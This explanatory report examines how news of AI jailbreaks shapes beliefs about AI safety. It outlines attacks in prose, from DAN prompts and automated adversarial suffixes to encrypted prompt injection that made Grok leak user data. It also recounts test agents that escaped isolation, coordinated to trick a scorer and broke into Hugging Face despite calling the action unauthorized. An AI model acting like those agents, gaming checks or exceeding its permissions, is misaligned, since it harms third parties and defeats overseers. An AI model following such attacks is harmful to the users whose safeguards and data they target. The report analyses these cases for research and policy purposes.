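# How jailbreak news shapes public and policymaker beliefs about AI safety

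## What is a jailbreak, and how could news of one change beliefs?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Security researchers, hobbyists and criminals all look for jailbreaks. Journalists report some of what they find, and some of those stories reach lawmakers. AI safety, in the broad sense, is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, and a jailbreak story shows readers a case where that work failed. Whether such stories change people's beliefs and whether changed beliefs then alter what governments do are separate questions that need different evidence.

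Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant that runs on a chatbot model, and wants it to give hints but never write the essay. A safeguard is any measure against misuse. Here it might be training the model to decline, a filter on its answers, or a rule that suspends the accounts of pupils who keep trying. A pupil who words a request so that the assistant writes the whole essay anyway has jailbroken it. Before term starts, the school could also pay somebody to try this and report back. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and it may well involve typing the same words as the pupil.

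A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In the school example, it would read each draft answer and block anything that looked like a finished essay. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tunes its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, which leaves a margin between what the classifiers block and what would do real damage. A person can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, such as writing the essay on *Macbeth* but no other essay. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviours, and it is the kind that worries Anthropic most.

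Anthropic has an obvious interest in this scheme, since the company classifies every jailbreak of its own Fable 5 model reported up to June 2026 as "minor", but the distinctions are still useful. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The four proposed measures are the jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how much skill and retrying it needs, and how easily someone could get hold of the technique. The industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic concedes, so a headline saying researchers have "jailbroken" a model could refer to almost anything on the scale. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a prohibited answer, does not measure how much harm the answers could do.

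### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents that misbehave

Headlines tend not to distinguish jailbreaks from two other kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the system. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the user may be entirely innocent. For example, a pupil asks the homework assistant to summarise a web page whose owner has planted a line telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand of trainers, and the summary recommends them. The other kind of failure involves no attacker. For example, the school asks the assistant to help raise the class's quiz results, and the assistant opens the teacher's files and changes the marks.

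Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for bad ends, and jailbreaks and prompt injection are both tools for it. Misalignment, by contrast, is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. A better filter on user requests would do little about the altered marks, because nobody asked for anything wrong.

The best-documented large case of misalignment so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to share. On July 21, 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. The fullest outside account of the models' behaviour is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt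 works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and "thought". (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, running commands as it goes.)

OpenAI had given the agents a test, ExploitGym, in which each agent must attack a practice program through one specified flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be attacked that way, which nobody had intended. OpenAI also meant the agents to work in isolation, but agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and within days roughly 1,200 were using this message board. Many of the messages were about how to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn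 how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test did not contain the check the agents were trying to get round.

The transcripts suggest that the agents knew what they were doing, contrary to early coverage. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. But the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found agents recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then joining it anyway. One agent quoted by OpenAI wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

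The agents' misbehavior was only partly unprompted. OpenAI had asked them to hack something, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full capabilities, but no human had asked them to attack this target. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could redact the report. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The conclusions about motive are therefore less certain than the break-in itself, which both companies confirm.

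The case shows why distinguishing jailbreaks from other incidents matters for public beliefs. The classifiers were off during the break-in, but a reader who takes it for a jailbreak will probably conclude that they failed. Wijk and colleagues did not test what would have happened with them on, but think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

### Three beliefs that the news might spread

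People who worry about the effect of jailbreak news usually fear it will lead others to believe that AI safety is hopeless, trivial, or mainly about offensive content. Each of these beliefs is too vague to test for until it is defined more precisely.

Someone who thinks safety is hopeless believes that a determined attacker will always get past safeguards, so work on them is wasted. In a survey, this person would say that neither companies nor governments can make AI safe, however much they spend. An official with this belief might stop funding tests of AI models because they seem useless, or might try to ban the models for the same reason. The strictness of a law therefore doesn't reliably show what its sponsors believe.

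Hopelessness is also easily confused with the more modest view, probably correct, that no safeguard is perfect. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, yet argues that several layers of defence make a successful attack difficult and limit what the attacker gains. A pollster who wants to measure hopelessness therefore has to ask whether safeguards are worth having. Asking whether people can get round them would not measure it, because the right answer is yes.

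Some people who believe AI safety is trivial think the danger is small, because the chatbot only said something silly and no one was hurt. Others accept that the danger may be real but think it is easy to fix, because the company will patch the flaw within days. A survey would need separate questions to tell these groups apart, since the first ranks AI near the bottom of a list of worries and the second trusts developers to deal with it. Policymakers from either group would behave much alike, leaving the matter to the companies and seeing no need for a public body that tests models.

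Someone who believes AI safety work is mainly about preventing offensive content, when a pollster asks for an example of unsafe AI, mentions slurs, sexual images or political bias before cyberattacks or weapons. A legislator with this belief might write age checks and content rules. One who dislikes content rules might instead cut a safety institute's budget on the ground that it is a censor, even though its staff work on computer security.

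A story may not move readers towards any of these three beliefs. Some may instead conclude that safety is important and needs more work, and a study that measured only those three would miss this.

### From an attack to a policy

In the longest route from an attack to a government decision, reporters cover the attack, readers grow concerned, and officials respond to their voters. Political scientists and media scholars have studied parts of this route for half a century, starting with agenda setting, the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were talking about, and compared the answers with how much space and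 airtime each issue got in the voters' newspapers, magazines and television news. The correlation for major news items was .967, close to the maximum of 1.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The study's tables list only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a high correlation can easily occur by chance with so few items. It also doesn't show whether editors were leading voters or following them. McCombs and Shaw said that the correlations did not prove their hypothesis but were what one would expect if it were true.

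Agenda-setting theory predicts that a run of prominent jailbreak stories will lead more people to name AI safety as a problem, but it doesn't predict what they will think of it. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press is often poor at telling people what to think but "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". If Cohen is right, heavy coverage should make people less likely to believe that the danger is small, without changing the other beliefs.

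Even when jailbreak news changes public opinion, that change may not affect policy. In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) used an experiment to measure how a single media event affected the general public, interest group leaders and policymakers. Both the public and government policymakers changed their views of how important the issue was, but the results suggested that the change in public opinion did not drive the policy response. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) note that media researchers have mostly studied the public's agenda and policy researchers the government's, with too little exchange between them. A poll showing that voters worry about jailbreaks is evidence about the public's agenda, but not about the government's.

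Jailbreak news can also influence officials directly, since they read it themselves. *Information and Arena*, a study of how politicians use the media, distinguishes between news as a source of information and news as an arena where politicians promote themselves and their issues. If a senator brings up a jailbreak at a hearing, the transcript wouldn't show whether the senator learned something from the story or had wanted an AI bill for years and found the story a useful example.

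Government officials learn of some attacks without any publicity. By Anthropic's account, the US government's temporary restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials whenever it identifies a significant jailbreak, and to give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards. The more common such arrangements become, the less governments need the news to learn that a safeguard has failed. Publicity may therefore have played no part in a policy that follows a well-publicised attack.

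Framing concerns what people conclude from an attack, as opposed to how much they attend to it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gives the standard definition, which is that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. The best-known demonstration, which Entman retells, is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72 per cent of their subjects chose a programme when it was described as saving 200 lives, but only 22 per cent chose the identical programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die.

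People framed the Hugging Face break-in in competing ways almost at once. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that national media had mostly adopted the framing in OpenAI's announcement, with headlines about models that "broke out" or a technology that "acted on its own". Such headlines present the model as the cause. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told the outlet that the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in testing such models with weak containment and too little monitoring. If OpenAI's conduct was the cause, the natural remedy is to hold the company responsible.

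If framing theory applies to jailbreaks, the examples reporters choose should strongly influence what readers believe. A newspaper can print a chatbot's obscene poem in full but cannot responsibly print working instructions for an attack. Coverage could therefore make readers more likely to think that safety is about offensive content, even if no reporter intends this. Entman stresses that what a text omits can matter as much as what it includes. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, so studies of news content alone cannot establish an effect on readers.

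Last, a sudden, relatively rare and widely noticed event, called a focusing event, can push a problem up the government's agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field of policy. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to expand the issue or contain it. The size of these effects depends on the event and on who is already organised around the problem.

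Most jailbreaks are poor candidates because they are frequent and usually hurt nobody, so the theory predicts that legislators will barely notice one more. The break-in at Hugging Face, which had a real victim and a nonhuman attacker, fits much better. Straight Arrow noted that in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That left very little time to draft a bill, so its sponsors probably had the idea already and the break-in gave them an occasion to introduce it.

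## How did jailbreaks become news?

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that got the chatbot to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". As DAN, ChatGPT would answer questions it normally refused. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the post rose to the top of a forum for ChatGPT users but got little attention elsewhere, because ChatGPT was not yet widely known. Over the next few weeks, other users rewrote the prompt each time it stopped working, perhaps because OpenAI was patching the flaw. The fifth version, which added an empty threat to end the chatbot's existence, went viral in February 2023 and got press coverage.

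The student, who gave only the first name Walker, had posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted". Other users got DAN to blame the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and to explain the order in which to pull out someone's teeth for maximum pain. Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* lists an argument that the Earth looks purple from space and an endorsement of violence against people for their race, gender or sexual orientation. *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (Dirks, 2023) reports that CNBC tried the prompt and got a violent haiku. CNBC's headline was *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules, or die*.

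None of this would have been much use to a criminal. Readers could easily have concluded that safeguards exist to stop a chatbot from being rude, and in early 2023 that was a large part of their purpose. The Washington Post gave bigotry, propaganda and phishing instructions as examples of what OpenAI was trying to block.

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine in the same month. A day later Kevin Liu, a Stanford student on leave to run a start-up, got it to reveal its code name, Sydney, and Microsoft's confidential instructions. Ars Technica covered this under the headline *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), but the attack was closer to a jailbreak because Liu was the user rather than a third party. Liu told The Washington Post that many AI safeguards "feel a little tacked-on" to systems that are still hazardous underneath.

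The Bing story that reached the front page of The New York Times (Fortune, 2023) was much less clearly a jailbreak. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), the columnist Kevin Roose described an exchange in which the chatbot professed its love for him and wrote that he was unhappily married and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. During the two-hour conversation, Roose had asked about the bot's "shadow self" (Fortune, 2023). McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reads the transcript as improvisation in which the bot followed Roose's cues.

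Roose obtained no dangerous information, and asking a chatbot about its dark side is hardly an attack. Even so, Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune two days later that Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to reassure the public.

### The first automated attacks

Hobbyists wrote their prompts by hand and had to start again whenever one stopped working. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could generate jailbreaks automatically. The team included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They developed their attacks on small models that anyone can download, then tried the same attacks on commercial models whose workings they could not inspect.

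Their test used 388 requests that a chatbot should refuse, on themes from profanity and discrimination to cybercrime and explosives. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill.

| Model | No attack | Best single attack text | At least one of several attack texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
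| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The figures usually quoted come from the last column, which assumes an attacker who keeps trying. An attack counted as a success if the model tried to do what the request asked, whether or not its answer would have worked, and an insult counted as much as a bomb recipe. Zou and colleagues noticed that the attacks succeeded less often on newer models. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because one of the small models they attacked had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which probably made the attacks work unusually well on OpenAI's models.

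Wired's Will Knight reported the attack first, according to Fast Company Middle East. The New York Times published its story (Metz, 2023) online on July 27 as "Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots", and ran it the next day on the front of the printed business section under a blunter headline, "Researchers Find A.I. Is Easy to Jailbreak". As proof, the researchers used a bomb-making tutorial, which the chatbots would refuse to write without the attack text.

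Metz wrote that anyone could now use "any of the leading chatbots" to produce almost unlimited harmful information. The story gave no success rates, so readers could not learn from it that Claude 2 had resisted about 98 per cent of the requests. The overstatement started with the researchers. They wrote in a caption in their paper that a single prompt "consistently circumvents" the safeguards of several commercial models, including Claude, but the harmful Claude 2 answer they display needed an extra step devised by hand. TechRadar went further than either, writing in a headline that the chatbots "can - and will - go to the dark side".

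In the Times story, Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also works for Google, called the paper "a game changer" and told Metz that more discoveries like it could lead to legislation. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said there was "no obvious solution". The companies could block the specific attack texts, but computer scientists had failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems. Of the 2023 stories, this one gave readers the strongest reasons to think safety was hopeless, but the reasons were technical and few readers could assess them.

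### Jailbreaking with White House support

Two weeks later, the companies invited the public to attack their models. The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release on Business Wire, reports 2,244 participants. They tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

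*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for a set of 21 tasks, and that the winners got a high-end graphics card. Most of the tasks were tame. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, lists one that involved getting a model to claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence. The slides also record a queue of about 2,500 people before the doors opened and a visit from Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office.

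The White House both supported and attended the DEF CON event. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written by a White House official, presented it as part of the Biden administration's work to protect Americans from harm and discrimination. Contestants were now performing a public service by doing much the same thing as the student who had broken OpenAI's rules with DAN.

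News coverage was correspondingly more sober. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), explained red-teaming and warned that people could too often get round the guardrails (the press's usual word for safeguards) against inaccurate information, bias and abuse. CyberScoop reported that the results exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. The final report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), covers problems with information integrity, privacy and harm to society, but not weapons.

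It's hard to say how much the event revealed about safety, because the numbers in the press release measure turnout, and a contest that rewards successful attacks will produce plenty of them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the 2023 challenge as a hunt for one-off prompts that would work on several models. The 2024 version was "less flashy and more procedural". Participants practised reporting flaws in a single model, using software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. That was probably more useful to developers, but it makes a duller story. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reported that the organisers of the 2023 event planned to present its results to the United Nations.

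### The encrypted prompts of August 2026

Three years later, attackers were still getting past chatbots' safeguards, but chatbots could do more. On August 20, 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which describes a technique its researcher Rony Utevsky developed to hide instructions from safeguards by encrypting them. Adversa used the technique to demonstrate two different kinds of attack.

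The attack on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was a prompt injection. When a user asked Grok to summarize a web page that Adversa had prepared, it sent the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and messages to a server Adversa controlled, without warning the user. The attack on Google's Gemini was a jailbreak, demonstrated by several paragraphs Gemini wrote about building an incendiary weapon.

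Adversa had told xAI about the flaw on June 3 and could still reproduce the attack on August 19. The attack's success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply since June, but Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters or its models.

The headlines divided along the same line. Some emphasized the data theft: Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026) and, five days later, the security company Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026). Others emphasized the defeated safeguards, including SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) and *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026). Readers of the first group learn that an AI assistant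 may leak private data, while readers of the second learn that guardrails don't work. No headline mentioned the incendiary weapon, or that the attack on Gemini had mostly stopped working.

Much of this coverage originated with one company, so it is less independent than it looks. The Register attributed its account to Utevsky, and SC Media took its story from Ars Technica.

The news also entered a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, links Grok directly to harm and lists passwords among the stolen data. Adversa, however, described a demonstration, reported no victims, and did not list passwords among the data Grok leaked. A separate attack on Microsoft's Copilot that week did extract a password, and Ars Technica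 and SC Media described both attacks together, so the entry probably mixes them up. The OECD warns that the database's contents are not its official views, but an analyst who counted the incidents in it would count this one as real harm.

### Did the proof become more serious?

The typical proof of a jailbreak largely shifted from rude poems to weapons, and the change came early. The bomb tutorial in The New York Times appeared only about five months after CNBC's haiku. After that, dangerous recipes became the standard example. Scientific American illustrated past jailbreaks with a recipe for napalm, and GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* covered a hacker using the name Amadon, who extracted bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT in 2024. Offensive content never disappeared from the coverage. Metz opens his story about the bomb tutorial by explaining that guardrails are there to prevent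 "hate speech, disinformation and other toxic material".

The headlines fit the claim much less well. Of all those quoted here, only GZERO Media's hints at a weapon. Most report that someone broke the safeguards but not what the chatbot then produced, so someone who reads only headlines can't tell whether it wrote a haiku or instructions for a bomb. Many also describe the chatbot as if it were a person. In 2023 it had an "evil twin" or a "dark side", and in 2026 Grok was "fooled" or "duped". None of the headlines about Grok named xAI, which by Adversa's account had known of the flaw for eleven weeks. In Entman's terms, they made the chatbot the cause of the problem and left out the company that could have fixed it.

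The DAN screenshots and the bomb tutorial showed text that a model should not have written, while Grok's leak showed a model taking an action, which became possible once chatbots could browse the web and run code. The most serious stories about cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage, concern real attacks rather than demonstrations. This account rests on a handful of prominent stories, and only a systematic sample of coverage could show what was typical.

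### Who supplies the stories, and why

Hobbyists created the first jailbreaks, mainly for fun. Alex Albert, who ran a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, told Fortune (2023) that getting past a refusal was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers within about two months, so jailbreaking could bring some recognition. Walker, by contrast, withheld a surname for fear of harassment.

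Academics want to warn people, and they also benefit from attention. One researcher told Scientific American that the aim was to "demonstrate to the world the challenges we face" with current models. Zou and colleagues argued that any dedicated team could have found their method, and that publishing it would add little harm because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. They informed the companies before publication and withheld some of their attack texts.

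The universities' interest is easier to see. Carnegie Mellon hosts a licensed reprint of Metz's article, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison's press office recorded Jha's "game changer" remark in *Researchers poke holes in safety controls of ChatGPT and other chatbots*. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University keeps a copy of an article about its own scientists, *Researchers Use AI Chatbot to Produce Prompts That Can 'Jailbreak' Other Bots* (Dela Cruz, 2023). Such a collection would be unlikely to include a paper on an attack that failed.

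Security companies that report jailbreaks also have products to sell. Adversa's article ends its advice to defenders by recommending the company's own platform, which it says stopped the attack. Cisco, whose 2025 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek made news, also sells AI security. Sceptical articles can serve as marketing too. Blue41, another security firm, argues that jailbreaks get a lot of media attention but have a "relatively modest" real-world impact, since the information is available elsewhere, and then invites readers to get in touch about the risks to their own organisation. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, and Adversa published dates, described its method and admitted that the Gemini attack had weakened. But a company with a product to sell has good reason to put its most alarming demonstration in the title, as Adversa did.

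Developers' policies can push researchers towards the press. Adversa did not report the Gemini jailbreak to Google because Google's vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks, and it went public about Grok after xAI did not answer two further messages. When a private report brings no reward or reply, publicity is the obvious remaining way to get a flaw fixed, or at least to get credit for finding it.

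Developers also publicise attacks on themselves, which lets them look candid and describe the event first. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face break-in, and most national media adopted its framing. A company that reports an attack it detected can present this as evidence that its monitoring works. Developers are also the only sources of jailbreak news with a strong interest in announcing that an attack failed. Because this interest is well known, people probably give such announcements less weight than they sometimes deserve.

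A jailbreak is one of the few technical stories that journalists can test themselves. CNBC needed only a web browser and a prompt from Reddit, and NBC News later ran a more serious test with questions about weapons. Testing a jailbreak gives the reporter an exclusive and a result they can quote if it is harmless enough to print.

Government testers have mixed motives for publicising jailbreaks. The White House could use DEF CON to show voters that it was doing something about AI. The Government Accountability Office, which has run its own tests, has good reason to publish because it works for Congress. An institute that depends on developers for early access to their models has more reason to be cautious, because developers might stop cooperating after a damaging headline. Such institutes may therefore know of many more jailbreaks than they publicise.

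## Which AI risks does the news stress?

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, January 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries, which gives a wider view than a handful of famous stories can. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same researchers (July 2025), covers six countries and uses different categories. Neither study set out to examine jailbreaks, but their figures should show whether the press mostly presents the dangers of AI as offensive content.

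### How the studies worked

Both studies drew on GDELT, a database of online news from around the world. The researchers searched it for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 containing any of about 40 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". For the January study, the search returned 1.2 million links. The researchers kept only links to national news outlets with a usable rating of political leaning, which left 163,314. Their software could download 42,853 of these articles, or 26 per cent. Most of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

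GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described some effect of an AI system and summarised each harm they mentioned in one sentence. This gave 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, starting from an existing list of AI risks and adding 16 categories for harms that did not fit. Their agreement score was 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement.

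GPT-4o, which sorted the rest, agreed with the humans much less, choosing the same broad category for 64 per cent of the hand-sorted summaries. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported results only for the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that the humans had found. Content safety qualified with exactly 70 per cent, but the humans agreed with only 58 per cent of the labels GPT-4o assigned in that category. The humans also judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no harm, and GPT-4o identified only about five of those, so the study probably overstates how much harm the news reports. GPT-4o's instructions defined existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying mistake. It still found 95 per cent of the cases in that category, presumably by relying on the category's name.

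The July study used the same procedure on 31,252 downloaded articles, 17.5 per cent of the links. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles, 7,983 of them American. The categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven broad groups. On 300 hand-sorted harms, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with an equivalent score of 0.60 in January. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the right cases and adds few wrong ones. However, the appendix prints the January instructions, with their longer list of categories, instead of the July ones, so outsiders cannot check exactly what GPT-4o received in July.

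The two studies share a period, a database, a model and most of their search terms. Where they agree, that is not independent confirmation.

### How much of the coverage is about offensive content?

In the January study, 50.9 per cent of the North American articles that reported a harm mentioned societal risks, mainly lost jobs, deception and interference in politics. Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Cognitive risks, such as relying on AI too much, appeared in 14.1 per cent, content safety in 7.6 per cent and existential risks in 6.7 per cent. An article could count towards several categories.

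The July study found socioeconomic and environmental harms in 37.3 per cent of American articles and misuse in 31.1 per cent. Discrimination and toxicity followed at 20.2 per cent, system safety failures at 20.0 per cent and misinformation at 19.5 per cent. Privacy and security (14.4 per cent) and unhealthy reliance on AI (9.2 per cent) were the least common.

Offensive content is far from the top of both lists, and even these figures exaggerate its share because the categories include other harms. The January study's "content safety" category includes help with building weapons. Of the 37 harms that the researchers sorted into it by hand, 12 concerned violence and extremism, and 23 concerned hate, toxicity or sexual content. Those 23 are about 2 per cent of the whole hand-sorted sample. The July study's "discrimination and toxicity" category includes biased mortgage decisions and a wrongful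 arrest after a facial recognition error, which have little to do with offensive content.

News coverage of AI risk in general is not limited to offensive content, but journalists may still use offensive content as their example when they write about safeguards. Somebody could read about AI taking jobs every week and still think that people who work on "AI safety" spend their time stopping chatbots from swearing. Neither study can test whether journalists favor such examples, because neither separates articles about safeguards from the rest.

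The shares also weight every article equally, so a front-page story counts no more than a short item deep in a website. Four business outlets, *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC, account for 30 per cent of the American sample in the July study, which probably raises the share of articles about jobs and the economy.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The studies put many of the same stories in different categories. The table applies their definitions to some examples.

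| Subject of the story | Category in the January study | Category in the July study |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes racist abuse | Content safety | Discrimination and toxicity |
| A lender's algorithm rejects black applicants | Legal and rights-related | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Someone uses AI to develop a weapon | Content safety | Misuse |
| Criminals use AI for a cyberattack | Legal and rights-related | Misuse |
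| A faked video misleads voters | Societal | Misuse |
| AI replaces office workers | Societal | Socioeconomic and environmental |
| AI escapes human control | Existential | System safety failures |
| Hackers exploit a flaw in an AI system | System and operational (left out) | Privacy and security |

The figure for discrimination and toxicity (20.2 per cent) is higher than the one for content safety (7.6 per cent) mostly because it includes discrimination. Worldwide, 13.0 per cent of articles in the January study mentioned discrimination and 8.3 per cent mentioned content safety problems. Together these come to about 21 per cent, without adjusting for articles that mention both.

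The January study has no single category for misuse. It also reports nothing on system failures, because GPT-4o found fewer than half of the cases that humans had put under "system and operational risks". GPT-4o's count, though unreliable, put 14.2 per cent of all harms in that category, nearly three times as many as in content safety. The category includes security flaws, so many jailbreak stories may be missing from the published shares.

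Jailbreak stories could fall under several risk categories in the July study. The MIT definition of privacy and security includes attacks that make an AI system produce unsafe output, which is close to the definition of a jailbreak. But its definition of toxic content covers advice on illegal acts, so a story about a bomb tutorial like the one in The New York Times could count as toxicity, or as misuse if the article stressed what a terrorist might do with it. Among the examples Allaham and colleagues quote, the closest to a jailbreak is a complaint that ChatGPT relies on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", which they list under system safety failures.

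### Differences between left and right

The July study compared its American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among articles that reported a harm, 36.1 per cent of those in right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxicity, against 24.9 per cent in left-wing outlets. The national figure of 20.2 per cent implies about 18 per cent for the more central outlets. Right-wing outlets also covered misuse more often than left-wing outlets, at 43.1 per cent against 36.2 per cent.

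Articles with the same risk label raised different concerns in left-wing and right-wing outlets. The right-wing examples of discrimination and toxicity include Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of colour, and fears that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia had biased it against conservatives. The right-wing examples of misuse include the government trying to "make AI woke". Left-wing outlets worried instead that AI would spread hate speech and far-right conspiracy theories. On system safety, the left-wing examples were about unreliable chatbots, while the right-wing ones were about human extinction.

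Much of the right-wing coverage seems to object to moderation that is too strong or politically slanted, which is almost the opposite of a jailbreak story. A regular reader of this coverage could easily conclude, without ever hearing of a jailbreak, that AI safety means policing speech.

The right-wing sample is also small and unusual. Of its roughly 460 articles, 430 come from five sites (Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post). *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business are classed as "right-center" instead, so the gap describes a group of opinionated websites better than conservative media as a whole. The January study probably found the same gap in a differently named category. In North America, right-wing outlets led on legal and rights-related risks, which included discrimination and free expression, with 42.9 per cent.

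### What has changed since October 2024?

Both samples end before state-backed hackers used Claude for espionage and long before the break-in at Hugging Face. Stories about real attacks may have raised the shares of coverage about misuse and system failures since then, but nobody has repeated either study on newer articles.

The most recent data come from a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, in which Shen (2026) searched The Wall Street Journal for articles containing at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. These articles rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the steepest rise after 2022.

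Shen then used software that finds recurring themes in text and matched the themes to the same seven MIT categories. Four categories had enough matching coverage to track from day to day: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The discrimination and toxicity category did not, nor did system safety. This is further evidence that offensive content does not dominate coverage, at least in a business newspaper. But a method that looks for recurring themes could miss jailbreak stories that appear a few times a year. The category labels are loose here too, since the peaks in "misinformation" came mainly from news about regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act.

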